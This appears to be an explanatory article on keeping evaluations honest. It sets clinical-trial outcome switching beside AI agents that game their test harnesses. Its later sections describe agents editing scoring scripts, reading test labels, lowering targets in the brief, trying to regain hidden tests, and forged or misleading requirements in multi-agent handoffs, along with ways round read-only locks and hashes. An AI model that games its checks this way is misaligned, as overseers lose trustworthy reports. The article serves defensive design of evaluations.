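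Blinding and the monitoring committee work by withholding information. A researcher who does not know which group is doing better has nothing to gain from changing the outcome, even with full permission to edit the plan. But the spam-filter agent sees its score after every run, so it can identify which changes to the test would help it.

### What researchers may still change

Much of a trial can change without affecting how its result is judged. Researchers can add hospitals, replace staff, reorder supplies and extend recruitment. E6(R3) tells sponsors to focus on the factors that matter most for patients' safety and the reliability of the results, instead of controlling every detail equally.

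Study 329 made some legitimate changes of this kind. It grew from six sites to 12 and reduced its recruitment target from 300 patients to 275. The second change could have been more dangerous, since researchers who can see the results may be tempted to stop at a favourable moment. It was defensible because of how the researchers made it.

The number of patients that a trial needs depends on how much their scores vary. A common rule of thumb gives the number per group as

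*n* ≈ 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the scores, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists. The protocol assumed a spread of 10 points and a difference of 4, which gives 100 patients per group. Partway through, the researchers examined 189 patients' scores without breaking the blinding and found a spread of only 8. The rule then gives 64 per group, and 275 patients in three groups comes to about 92 each. The researchers had learned how variable the scores were without learning which treatment was ahead, and they recorded the new target in an amendment.

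Researchers can change outcomes too, if they follow the procedure for amending the protocol and report the change. For example, a better way of measuring a disease may appear during a trial that lasts several years. Under CONSORT 2025, researchers should report any important change made after the start, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, and give the reason. Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study, identifying two outcomes as added after the start.

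### Has registration reduced false successes?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

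Registration could plausibly have caused the drop. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

However, all the trials in this sample published after 2000 were registered and none of those published before 2000 were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Kaplan and Irvin themselves say that they cannot infer a cause.

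They considered several other explanations. Tougher comparisons don't seem to be responsible, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to add a benefit. The funding institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials, and reporting standards had become stricter in other ways.

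The outcomes had also changed. By a rough count of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier ones used a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder for a drug to reduce. This cannot explain the whole drop, because trials with a significant benefit also became rarer among those that counted such events, falling from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

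The timing of registration is another problem for the causal explanation. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a trial was registered before publication, not before enrolment. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers could not have registered their outcomes there at the outset. Registering later could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the very end, but journal editors now require registration before enrolment.

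Comparing registered and unregistered trials within one field gives less encouraging results. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 169 acupuncture trials that named a primary outcome. The result was significant in 53% of the registered trials and 56% of the unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trials registered in advance had significant results slightly more often than the others (58% against 51%), but that difference could also be due to chance. This comparison is imperfect too, because researchers who register may differ from those who don't, for instance by running better-designed trials of more promising treatments. Still, it suggests that registration alone does not produce a drop like the one in the heart trials.

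Neither study settles the question. An experiment that randomly required registration for some trials and not others could, but it would now break the rules that protect patients and readers. The evidence that registration makes switching detectable is better, since the COMPare team relied on registry entries for more than half of its trials.

Even that benefit depends on registering in time. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* looked at 362 trials in digestive and liver medicine journals between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, but 63 of those registrations (20%) were retrospective. Researchers who register retrospectively can list an outcome they have already seen succeed.

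### The gap that editable registries leave

Registries let researchers update their entries, because plans change for good reasons and patients looking for a trial need current information. But an update can also hide a switched outcome. Suppose researchers register "mood after eight weeks" as their outcome in 2010. In 2013, with the data in, they change the entry to "sleep after eight weeks", and in 2014 they publish the result for sleep. A reviewer who checks the current entry in 2014 will find that it agrees with the article. Similarly, if an agent lowered the target in `brief.md` and then reported meeting it, a reviewer would find that the file and the report agree.

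Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, measured how often researchers change a trial's registered primary outcome after the trial starts. They retrieved every past version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. The primary outcome had changed in 393 trials (23%). In 142 (8%) the change was major, meaning that the researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 131 trials, the researchers changed the registered primary outcome after they had published results.

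For a random sample of 292 trials, Holst and colleagues also read the published articles. In 120 trials (41%), the article differed from the latest registry entry, so a reviewer comparing the two would have found a discrepancy. In another 41 (14%), the article matched the latest entry, but an earlier version named or described the primary outcome differently. A reviewer who looked only at the latest entry would have missed these changes. Only two of the 161 articles with either kind of change mentioned it.

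Most of the hidden changes were small, and only 13 of the 41 trials, about 4% of the whole sample, had a major one. The others involved details such as when the outcome was measured, or only a fuller description. Many small changes are harmless, but some can matter, since a drug that relieves pain after 24 hours may have no effect after 48. The raters agreed only moderately at first on whether an article matched its registry entry, partly because 48 articles did not say which outcome was primary. The study also has no record of when the trial researchers first saw their results, so it cannot show how many changed an outcome because of what they had found.

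Disclosure may be better in some areas. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changes to the original primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries for early COVID-19 trials. The trial researchers justified eight of the 19 in print, a far higher share than in the German sample.

The information needed to close the gap already exists, because both registries in the German study keep their old versions. A checker has to compare the article with the entry from the start of the trial and follow every later change. Holst and colleagues collected the versions automatically but still needed people to judge the differences. They suggest that journals assign trained staff to this checking and that registries mark major changes. Giving reviewers more information may not be enough. The TARG group describes a trial, published by Jones and colleagues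 in 2022, that gave journals' peer reviewers details of each study's registration and found no reduction in discrepancies.

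## Which parts of the test harness must be closed to the agent?

Researchers running a trial may add hospitals or reorder supplies, but they may not quietly replace the primary outcome. An agent's files need similar sorting, because an agent that could write to nothing could do no work. Two questions settle most cases:

- Could changing this part raise the reported score while the work stays the same?
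- Could changing it hide that this had happened?

If either answer is yes, the agent should not be able to write to that part.

### Applying the two tests

In the spam-filter job, both answers are yes for `score.py`. Adding one line raises the accuracy from 90% to 92.02% without changing the filter, and adding another could make the script record that it had counted all 1,000 messages. If the agent adds examples of new spam to `train.csv`, the score may also rise, but only because the filter has changed.

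The agent also shouldn't be able to read any part of the harness that would let it reach the score without doing the work. An agent that can read `test.csv` can copy the labels into its filter even if it can't alter the file. Agents can also find answers outside the test data. NIST notes that agents working on SWE-bench found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. It also cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

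| Part | Could a change raise the score alone? | Could a change hide this? | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Yes, by skipping hard cases | Yes, by printing a normal-looking report | Read |
| Test data and labels | Yes, by deleting or relabelling cases | Yes, since a rerun would use the same altered data | Neither |
| Data splits (which examples are for training and which for testing) | Yes, by moving hard cases out of the test | Yes, since test cases would pass as training data | Read the training part |
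| Test runner settings | Yes, by switching tests off | Yes, by suppressing errors | Read |
| Clock and compute budget | Yes, by giving one version extra training time | Yes, by recording false times | Read |
| Rule that picks the best version | Yes, by choosing whichever version got lucky | Yes, by dropping the others from the comparison | Read |
| Results logs | Yes, if anyone takes the score from them | Yes, by deleting entries | Read, while the test harness adds entries |
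| Permissions | Yes, by opening any part above | Yes, by restoring them afterwards | Read |
| The agent's own tests | No, if they don't count towards the result | No | Read and write |
| The work itself | No, because the work has then changed | No, if it runs apart from the scorer | Read and write |

The time limit on training is easy to overlook, but it must be closed to the agent. When an agent is comparing training methods, a worse method may win if it trains for ten minutes instead of five. The rule for choosing among saved versions of a model must also be closed. Training usually produces many versions, and an agent that can choose one after seeing the final test scores may pick one that scored well by chance.

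In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) locked nearly all of these parts. Their agents looked for better ways to train a model, for instance by choosing which mathematics examples it should learn from. The software around the agents fixed the data splits, the training budget, the scorer and the rule for picking a saved version of the model. It returned each result as a record that nobody could change, and it never showed the agents the scores on test cases held out for the final evaluation.

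The agents still found improvements within these limits. On the 30-problem benchmark used to guide the search, a model trained on the agents' selection solved 56.7% of the problems at least once in repeated attempts, compared with 43.3% for a model trained on a random selection. The difference is only four problems. The average over four held-out benchmarks rose less, from 59.7% to 65.6%.

It is less clear whether agents should be able to read the scoring code. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several agents develop programs together. The system copies the scoring code to a private folder at the start, so the agents can submit a program and see its score but not how it was computed. This makes loopholes harder to find, but it also leaves an agent unable to tell a mistake in its program from a bug in the scorer. Hiding the tests also had a drawback in *ImpossibleBench*, which read-only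 tests avoided.

### Dividing the files without locking them

A project can separate these parts without enforcing the separation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, set an agent to improve the training code of a small language model overnight. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` holds the fixed parts, including the data preparation, the evaluation code and the time limit.
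- `train.py` holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` holds the instructions, which a human writes and revises.

The agent changes `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. Because only one file changes, a person can review the edits fairly easily.

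The agent is told not to alter the evaluation, but nothing technical prevents it from doing so, as the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch* point out. *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide (2026)* lists editing `prepare.py`, installing packages and changing the evaluation among the actions that `program.md` forbids. The same instructions tell the agent to write its own results log and to apply the rule for keeping or discarding a change. The time limit is even less protected. `prepare.py` sets it at 300 seconds, but the training loop in `train.py` enforces it, so an agent could remove the limit by editing only the file it is allowed to edit.

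According to the notes, the written instructions were enough for this project with Claude as the agent. That is plausible for a small experiment whose owner reads the changes in the morning. Karpathy, quoted in Fortune (2026), says a swarm of agents could pursue any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, but nobody would read every change a swarm made. In the Dreadnode tests, even the severe instruction did not stop every agent from cheating. Askarbekuly and colleagues enforced a similar division of files with write protection.

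### An experiment with four levels of access

RewardHackingAgents, a benchmark Atinafu and Cohen published in March 2026, tests what happens when only some of the parts are locked. In each of its three machine-learning tasks, the agent has to improve a different model. One predicts credit risk from tables of figures, another classifies small photographs, and the third judges whether a sentence is positive or negative.

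Each run starts with a fresh copy of the task's files. The agent proposes edits, and the surrounding software applies them, trains the model, evaluates it and records which files the training code opened. Atinafu and Cohen compared four settings:

- **Open:** the agent could edit the evaluation script, and the training code could read the test data.
- **Scorer locked:** the software ignored the agent's copy of the evaluation script and computed the score from an untouched copy elsewhere. The training code could still read the test data.
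- **Test data blocked:** the software refused any attempt by the training code to open the test data, but the agent could edit the evaluation script.
- **Both:** the software applied both protections.

The first experiment used a scripted attacker, a fixed program that edits the evaluation script and reads the test data during training. It ran 120 times in each setting with each of two language models. The second experiment used natural agents, which had the ordinary instruction to improve the score and no suggestion that they should cheat. They ran 240 times in each setting with each model. The results were the same for both models.

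| Setting | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Natural runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking the scorer didn't prevent leakage, and the scorer was still open to tampering when only leakage was blocked. For the scripted attacker, this follows almost directly from the design, since editing an unused script cannot change the score. The scripted runs confirm that the protections worked as built, but they don't show what a more resourceful attacker could do.

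The natural agents never tried to read the test data during training, so locking the scorer was enough for them. This probably doesn't generalise to other agents, since Codex memorised test answers in the recitation study.

### Did half of the agents really tamper?

The 50% rate is hard to interpret because it combines two variants of the natural agent. Atinafu and Cohen ran the "naive" and "instruction" variants equally often. If one variant edited the evaluation script every time and the other never did, the overall rate would be exactly 50% for both models.

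The numbers fit this explanation well. If every run had an independent 50% chance of an attempt, a model would make exactly 120 attempts in 240 runs only about 5% of the time, and both models would do so about 0.3% of the time. The result may therefore describe one badly behaved setup rather than a general tendency to tamper in half of all runs. However, the paper's summary gives the rate as approximately 50%, so the figures may be rounded, and Atinafu and Cohen do not report the variants separately.

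They also count any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, which could include harmless edits. Many edits clearly mattered, because reported scores in the settings with an open scorer were often well above the reference scores. But in those settings the agent could also edit the code in the workspace that computed the reference scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The models also limit the findings, because both were small and dated by the time of publication. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the Qwen model has 7 billion. Current agents are far more capable. The tested agents could only propose edits, whereas most coding agents can also run commands. The block on test data worked inside the training program, so it could miss a read by another program that the training program started.

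With a control agent that made no edits, applying both protections added about 2% to the median running time, and the software raised no false alarms in 960 runs. With natural agents, locking the scorer added 25–31%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute this to the larger number of evaluations in those runs, each of which also needed a trusted computation.

### How a lock works

The simplest lock marks a file as read-only, but the agent may be able to get around it. On Unix-like systems, the account that owns a file can remove the mark, and an account that can write to a folder can usually delete and replace a read-only file in it. The mark protects `score.py` only if the agent runs under a separate account that owns neither the file nor the folder. The alternative is to keep the file on storage that is read-only for the whole sandbox.

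*RecreationWorld* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents rebuild an application after seeing only its running interface. Each agent works under its own account with few rights. Before the run starts, the software tests the permissions by trying to reach the protected files from that account. If the isolation fails, the researchers discard the run and don't count it against the model.

When the agent finishes, the software stops every program the agent left running and freezes the agent's work. Otherwise, one of those programs could alter the files while the scorer was reading them. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents on the work of senior engineers, takes the same precaution. It also copies its marking guide into the container only after the agent's turn has ended, so the agent can't read the guide while working.

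The most dependable protection is never to use the agent's copy of the scorer. The company keeps the original `score.py` and `test.csv` outside the workspace, takes only `filter.py` from the agent and runs the originals on it. This produces a trusted score, which is one computed outside the agent's reach from untouched copies of the scoring code and data. Any changes the agent makes to the `score.py` in its folder then have no effect on the score. The software must also take the score directly from the scorer. *sudo L7* does this, and never accepts a grade from a file that the agent could have modified.

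The numbered packs in Study 329 gave similar protection, because a doctor who altered the local paperwork could not have changed what was in the capsules.

Unlike locking a file, recording its hash only detects edits. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. Suppose the company records the hash of `score.py` before the agent starts and computes it again afterwards. If the agent has added the line about unreadable characters, the two hashes will differ, but the log will already contain 92.02%. The company will know that the score is unreliable, but it will still have to rerun the original script to find out that the true figure is 90%.

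The recorded hash also has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could replace it with the hash of the edited file. The hash covers only the files somebody chose to include. If `score.py` calls a software library to compute the accuracy, a change to the library does not change the script's hash. In Atinafu and Cohen's second setting, "evalhashlock", the software recorded whether the evaluation script's hash had changed, but the hash did not protect the score, which came from the untouched copy.

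### When an untouched scorer gives a false result

To score the filter, `score.py` has to run `filter.py`, which the agent wrote. If both run as one program, code in `filter.py` can change the scoring function in memory. The `score.py` file on disk stays unchanged, so its hash stays the same.

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, found weaknesses of this kind in several widely used evaluation frameworks:

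- Inspect AI runs its scorers outside the agent's sandbox, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code usually does so in the sandbox where the agent worked.
- METR's Task Standard runs the scoring code in the agent's own container and relies on a separate user account to protect it.
- SWE-bench applies the agent's change in a fresh container but reads the result from a log, to which the agent's code can add lines while the tests run.

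In each of these cases, the scoring code is trustworthy but takes measurements in an environment that the agent's code can influence. Moving everything to a clean container helps only partly. In an experiment cited by Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and others did this for tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and repeatedly strengthened the checks. The strongest attacker that could read the checks still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

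Their own framework, SplitBench, separates running the work from judging it. Applied to the spam filter, it would copy `filter.py` into a fresh environment that contains no labels. A trusted program outside would send in the text of each message, receive the answer "spam" or "genuine", and compare it with the label. Even if the filter's code took over the whole environment, it could only send back answers, without access to the labels that show which are right. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets a new environment so that nothing left over from one can affect the next.

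Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. Agents also devised 429 attacks during conversion. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers required every converted task to reject its attacks.

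In a harder trial, new attackers could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the rest passed because of a flaw in the framework, and most exploited weak tests already in the original tasks. This supports letting agents read the scoring code, provided that the answers are kept elsewhere and the agent's code runs separately from the judge. In the more common frameworks, hiding the code may still be worthwhile.

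### When the agent may edit its own harness

The table is harder to apply to a self-improving agent, because the agent's work includes editing its own harness, which normally controls permissions and keeps records. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose a fixed rule that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. An agent that can widen its own access can get past every other lock, so they recommend that a modified harness never have broader access to files, networks or other programs than the version it came from. Logs should be kept outside the sandbox in a form that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

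We can check whether this covers enough by using Wang and colleagues' classification of harness edits, which distinguishes edits by whether they affect how a version runs, how the system evaluates it, which version the system selects, what it records, or what it passes on to later versions. The table above covers the first four. The last includes the notes and learned rules that an agent saves for its successors, which can't be locked completely because the agent needs to write them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest treating them as untrusted input, tracking where each came from, and retesting old versions of the harness when the safety rules change.

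These restrictions leave an agent plenty of room to improve the harness. In a small experiment, Shah and Kathrotia let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon edit a 142-line harness meant to help another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, repair bugs from SWE-bench. Carbon could edit one module at a time. An edit was adopted only if the new code ran, the harness did no worse on a separate set of tasks, and the cost stayed below a limit. The tests that decided whether a bug was fixed ran outside the harness.

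With the original harness, the model solved 2 of 40 held-out tasks (5%). With the gated edits, it solved 16 (40%) and used less than half as much text per task. The gate rejected one edit to raise the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18 because it improved results on the development tasks but not on the separate ones. A version without a gate solved 17 tasks but cost almost ten times as much to run as the gated one.

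With only forty tasks, the difference between 16 and 17 isn't meaningful, but the rise from 2 to 16 is too large to be chance. The experiment also had no condition in which the model could edit its grader, so it doesn't show how much tampering the external tests prevented.

A lock also prevented a failure that a written rule did not. When Carbon could only add written rules, the first was that the agent must never finish with an empty or untested change. On the held-out tasks from a second software project, the share of runs that ended that way rose from 15% to 30%. Under the gated edits, the harness blocked the agent from finishing with such a change, and the share fell to zero.

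### Proposals that reached for the hidden tests

*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a model while a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the harness around it. The second model could change the prompts, the tools and the main loop, but not the training software or the evaluator. The evaluator counted a bug as repaired only if all the tests for the bug passed and no working feature broke.

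An edited harness could still undermine this evaluator without changing it, by copying the hidden tests into the text the model reads. Chen and colleagues disabled this copying in the starting harness and added a check that rejected any proposal to restore it. In a separate six-round search, the check rejected all six of the second model's proposals for trying to regain access to the tests. In the main run, the researchers inspected the code of the five admitted harnesses and found no such access.

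Six proposals from one search are too few to estimate a general rate, as Chen and colleagues say, and their inspection doesn't rule out other routes to the same information. Still, the case shows why the table lists the test data as closed to reading as well as writing. The fixed evaluator would have counted a repair copied from the hidden tests as a success.

Their system also had a less obvious weakness. During training, the software chose which groups of attempts to learn from by reading a field called "test_score", which the editable harness filled in. In the starting harness, this field held the share of tests passed, but some later versions added credit for good working habits, such as searching the code before editing it. Chen and colleagues disclose this, and it didn't affect the final evaluation, which used the strict test results. Under the first of the two tests, however, the trusted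 software should have computed the score itself.

### The agent's own checks

One of the edits that passed Shah and Kathrotia's gate rewrote the part of the harness that checks the work before the agent stops. The original had let everything through. The new version let the agent finish only if it had changed something, the changed files compiled and a test run succeeded. A rule against editing any test would have blocked this improvement.

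The agent's own checks can stay editable because the external grader doesn't depend on them. If the agent weakens them, it submits worse work and its external score falls. The spam-filter agent might write a `check.py` that tries each new version on 50 training messages, and later delete the ten slowest messages. At worst, it would miss some mistakes that the company's copy of `score.py` would then count.

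This holds only if nobody treats the agent's checks as evidence. If a manager approves the filter because the agent reports that everything in `check.py` passed, that file has become part of the test harness, and the agent can change the verdict by deleting ten messages from it.

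## Must the brief and the success criteria be locked as well?

A company can keep the scorer and the test data out of the agent's reach and still come to a false verdict. Suppose it runs its own copies of `score.py` and `test.csv` on the agent's spam filter and gets a correct score of 90.0%. Whether that score counts as success depends on `brief.md`, which the agent can still edit.

### Changing the task instead of the test

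The agent could lower the target in the brief from 92% to 90%, and the unchanged filter would pass. It could also keep the target and add a sentence to the brief excluding image-only messages. If the test data contain 30 such messages and the filter gets 24 of them wrong, a manager who follows the brief will exclude all 30 and count 894 correct out of 970, or 92.2%.

Similarly, if the company had lowered the 4-point minimum in Study 329's protocol to 1.5, paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage would have met it, though the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

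A requirement can also disappear without anyone editing the brief. Suppose the brief also forbids blocking mail from existing customers. After some hours, the agent harness summarizes the record of the work to free up space, and the summary keeps the 92% target but drops the rule about customers. The agent then makes the filter stricter, reaches 92.5%, and blocks several customers' invoices. Because `score.py` counts all errors equally, the trusted score doesn't reflect the broken rule.

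### Loss and tampering

Lowering the target and narrowing the scope are tampering. The missing customer rule is a loss, in which a requirement is unintentionally dropped or weakened as agents summarise text or pass it on. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates tampering from loss because they need different remedies. Write-protecting `brief.md` would stop the agent from changing the target or the scope. It would not help with the customer rule, because the rule is still in the file and the agent is now working from the summary, which omits it.

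Losing information from the request is a particular danger when one agent reads it and others do the work. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Li and Wang that measured how often facts about company policy weakened along the way. They weakened 0% of the time when a single agent did everything and 85% of the time when a coordinating agent delegated parts of the job.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe one remedy, a harness built at Anthropic that regularly shows the agents the original specification again. They warn that automatic summaries lose detail and can drift from what they summarise.

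### Signing each requirement

Chen and colleagues tested a stricter method on 48 small office decisions, such as granting access to a computer system or approving a payment. A coordinating agent read each request and wrote a handoff for two worker agents. Each worker proposed part of the decision, and another agent, the merger, combined the proposals. Each request contained two mandatory requirements, mixed in with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft rule. The researchers designed the tasks so that a merger that lost the key requirement and followed only the preferences would violate that requirement.

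The method has five steps:

1. The coordinating agent copies each requirement word for word and adds a condition that a program can check. For the spam filter, the quote might be "must not block mail from existing customers" and the condition "blocked customer messages = 0".
2. Ordinary code drops any item whose quote does not appear in the request or whose condition it cannot read.
3. The code signs the list. A signature resembles a hash, but computing it takes a secret key. No model ever sees the key, so an agent cannot change the list and produce a signature that matches.
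4. When the list reaches the other agents, code checks the signature and stops the job if anything has changed.
5. Code tests the final decision against every condition. The merger gets one chance to repair a decision that fails, and if the repair fails too, the system takes no action.

The researchers compared this with several simpler handoffs, including free text, a structured data format with no checks, and the same list of requirements without a signature. They tested each under normal conditions, with the handoff compressed to at most 120 words, and under three attacks. In one attack, they altered a requirement on its way to the other agents. In another, they sent a worker a false notice that the user had revised the requirement. In the third, they sent the merger a false notice that it was only advisory.

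With Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, 69.4% of the attacked runs using the structured format ended with the system carrying out a decision that broke a requirement. With signed lists, the figure fell to 9.0%.

The signature accounts for only part of this. When the attack altered a requirement in transit, violating decisions fell from 91.7% to zero, which the design guarantees because the code rejects any altered list. In the other two attacks, the list arrived intact, so the signature had nothing to detect. The check on the final decision reduced the rate in those attacks from 64.6% to 14.6% and from 52.1% to 12.5%. Without a signature, that check did little against an altered list. The system carried out a violating decision in 79.2% of those runs, because the code compared the decision with the forged requirement.

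Compressing the handoff raised the share of violating decisions from 62.5% to 75.0% with free text but left it unchanged with the structured format (56.2%) and the signed list (14.6%). A fixed structure therefore kept requirements from being lost in a summary, at least when the instructions were to keep the format, but it didn't make the agents follow them.

Code was also a better checker than a language model. Of the same 61 violating decisions, the code caught 78.7% and the language model caught 59.0%. The language model also raised far more false alarms.

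### What the signed lists cost

Chen and colleagues repeated the main tests on 36 of the tasks with two other small models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b. In the table, "correct" means the system carried out a decision that met every requirement. In the remaining runs, it refused to act or failed to produce a usable result.

| Model and condition | Violating, structured | Violating, signed | Correct, structured | Correct, signed |
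|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, altered in transit | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no attack | 2.8% | 11.1% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, altered in transit | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b, no attack | 8.3% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| gemma-4-12b, altered in transit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With Qwen3-8B and no attack, the signed list cut violations without raising the number of correct decisions. The system instead refused in many cases that it would otherwise have decided wrongly, which is an improvement if a person can step in but a nuisance otherwise.

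The other two models rarely broke a requirement without the method, so it had little to improve, and it introduced new errors. gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list in 8 of the 36 tasks, and when either model misread a requirement, the code enforced the misreading. Violations rose from 2.8% to 11.1% and from 8.3% to 16.7%, an increase of three tasks for each model, and the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the increases. The drop in completed work is much larger. For these models, the only reason to sign is to protect against tampering in transit.

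Even there, the signed system never completed the task, because it stopped when it detected the alteration. An attacker could therefore still block the task, though not change its outcome. A harness that kept the original list could fetch it again and continue, much as a company can rerun its own copy of `score.py`.

All three models are small, and the tasks had only two requirements, both easy to express as arithmetic. Stronger models would probably misread fewer requests, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any flagship models.

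### A valid signature on the wrong requirement

A signature proves that nobody has changed the list since the code signed it, but not that the list was right to begin with. Suppose the company asked for 92% accuracy on all messages and the agent recorded the requirement as "catch 92% of spam". The signature would protect the wrong measure, and every later check would pass.

Errors in the requirement lists that models wrote were the main source of the remaining violations. In Qwen3-8B's lists, 54 of 139 items were preferences recorded as mandatory, and the key requirement was missing or wrong in about a fifth of the lists. When the researchers supplied a correct list instead, violating decisions fell to zero in every condition.

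They then attacked this step directly by adding one misleading line to the text that the coordinating agent read before drawing up the list. Violating decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all 76 of these violating runs, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. The rule that every quote must appear in the request gave no protection because the misleading line was now part of the request.

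The list therefore needs checking before anyone signs it. Chen and colleagues wrote automatic checks and applied them to the recorded runs. The most useful check searched the user's text for words of obligation, such as "must" or "never", and blocked signing if the list did not cover the sentences containing them. Together the checks would have blocked all 76 violating decisions. They would also have blocked 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. Only 4 of the 22 ordinary Qwen3-8B requests they blocked would have succeeded. Another 7 would have led to a violating decision, and the other 11 had ended without a decision anyway.

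The perfect blocking rate is a best case, because the researchers took some of the word lists from the wording of their own attacks. A misleading line phrased differently might get past the lists. The alternative is to show the list to the person who made the request and ask whether it is right. Similarly, an ethics committee reads a trial's protocol before it takes effect.

### Freezing the plan for an analysis

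Some jobs give the agent a question to answer and no target to reach. For example, an agent that analyses medical data might be asked whether a certain part of the brain shrinks in people with a particular disease. The success criteria are then the rules for what counts as a finding, and an agent that can change them after seeing the results can nearly always find something to report.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the trial-protocol approach to agents that analyse brain scans. The agent first turns the question into a plan that a program can read. For Alzheimer's disease, the plan might predict that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, is smaller in patients than in healthy people. The plan specifies the groups, the measurement, the expected direction, the variables to adjust for, separate datasets for the main analysis and replication, the number of tests and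 the thresholds for success.

The software computes the plan's hash and freezes the plan before it reads any outcome data. Fixed scripts then run the analysis. The agent writes a summary of the results, and the software discards any number in the summary that doesn't match the record. The agent has no say in whether the finding may be reported, which depends on five checks:

- **Number of tests:** the result must stay significant after correction for every test tried. The software uses the agent's logged history as well as the number in the plan, so under-declaring doesn't help.
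- **Confounds:** if the groups differ in where or how they were scanned, the analysis must adjust for it. Otherwise, a difference between two hospitals' scanners could look like a difference between patients and healthy people.
- **Power:** the study must have at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb used for Study 329, that takes about 178 people per group.
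- **Stability:** for a single measure, the software repeats the analysis in 24 reasonable ways, for instance with different rules for extreme values, and at least 60% of the versions must agree.
- **Replication:** the effect must appear again, in the same direction, in the separate dataset.

Users choose one of three standards before seeing any results. "Screen" applies the checks on tests and confounds, "Replicate" adds replication, and "Full" applies all five checks.

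### How well the fixed checks worked

To test the checks, Wei and colleagues built 150 claims, each with a deliberate flaw, such as scanning patients and healthy people mostly at different sites or picking a result from many tests without correcting for the number of tests. They also collected claims on which the published literature gives an answer. For the comparison with other methods, they used 31 claims that the literature supports and 15 that it does not.

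| Method | Flawed claims accepted | Literature-supported claims accepted | Literature-unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules from another agent system | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| One language model as judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significant in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three language-model critics | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
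| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the flawed claims, while the other methods accepted 23–38%. Its highest acceptance rate for claims that the literature supports was 61%, under the loosest standard, which also let through 40% of the unsupported ones.

The rates are near zero partly because Wei and colleagues designed the flawed claims to break the rules that the checks enforce. On the literature claims, the Full standard did about as well as simply requiring a significant result in every dataset. Most of its advantage on the flawed claims came from the check on confounds. Without that check, Full would have accepted 24 percentage points more of the flawed claims.

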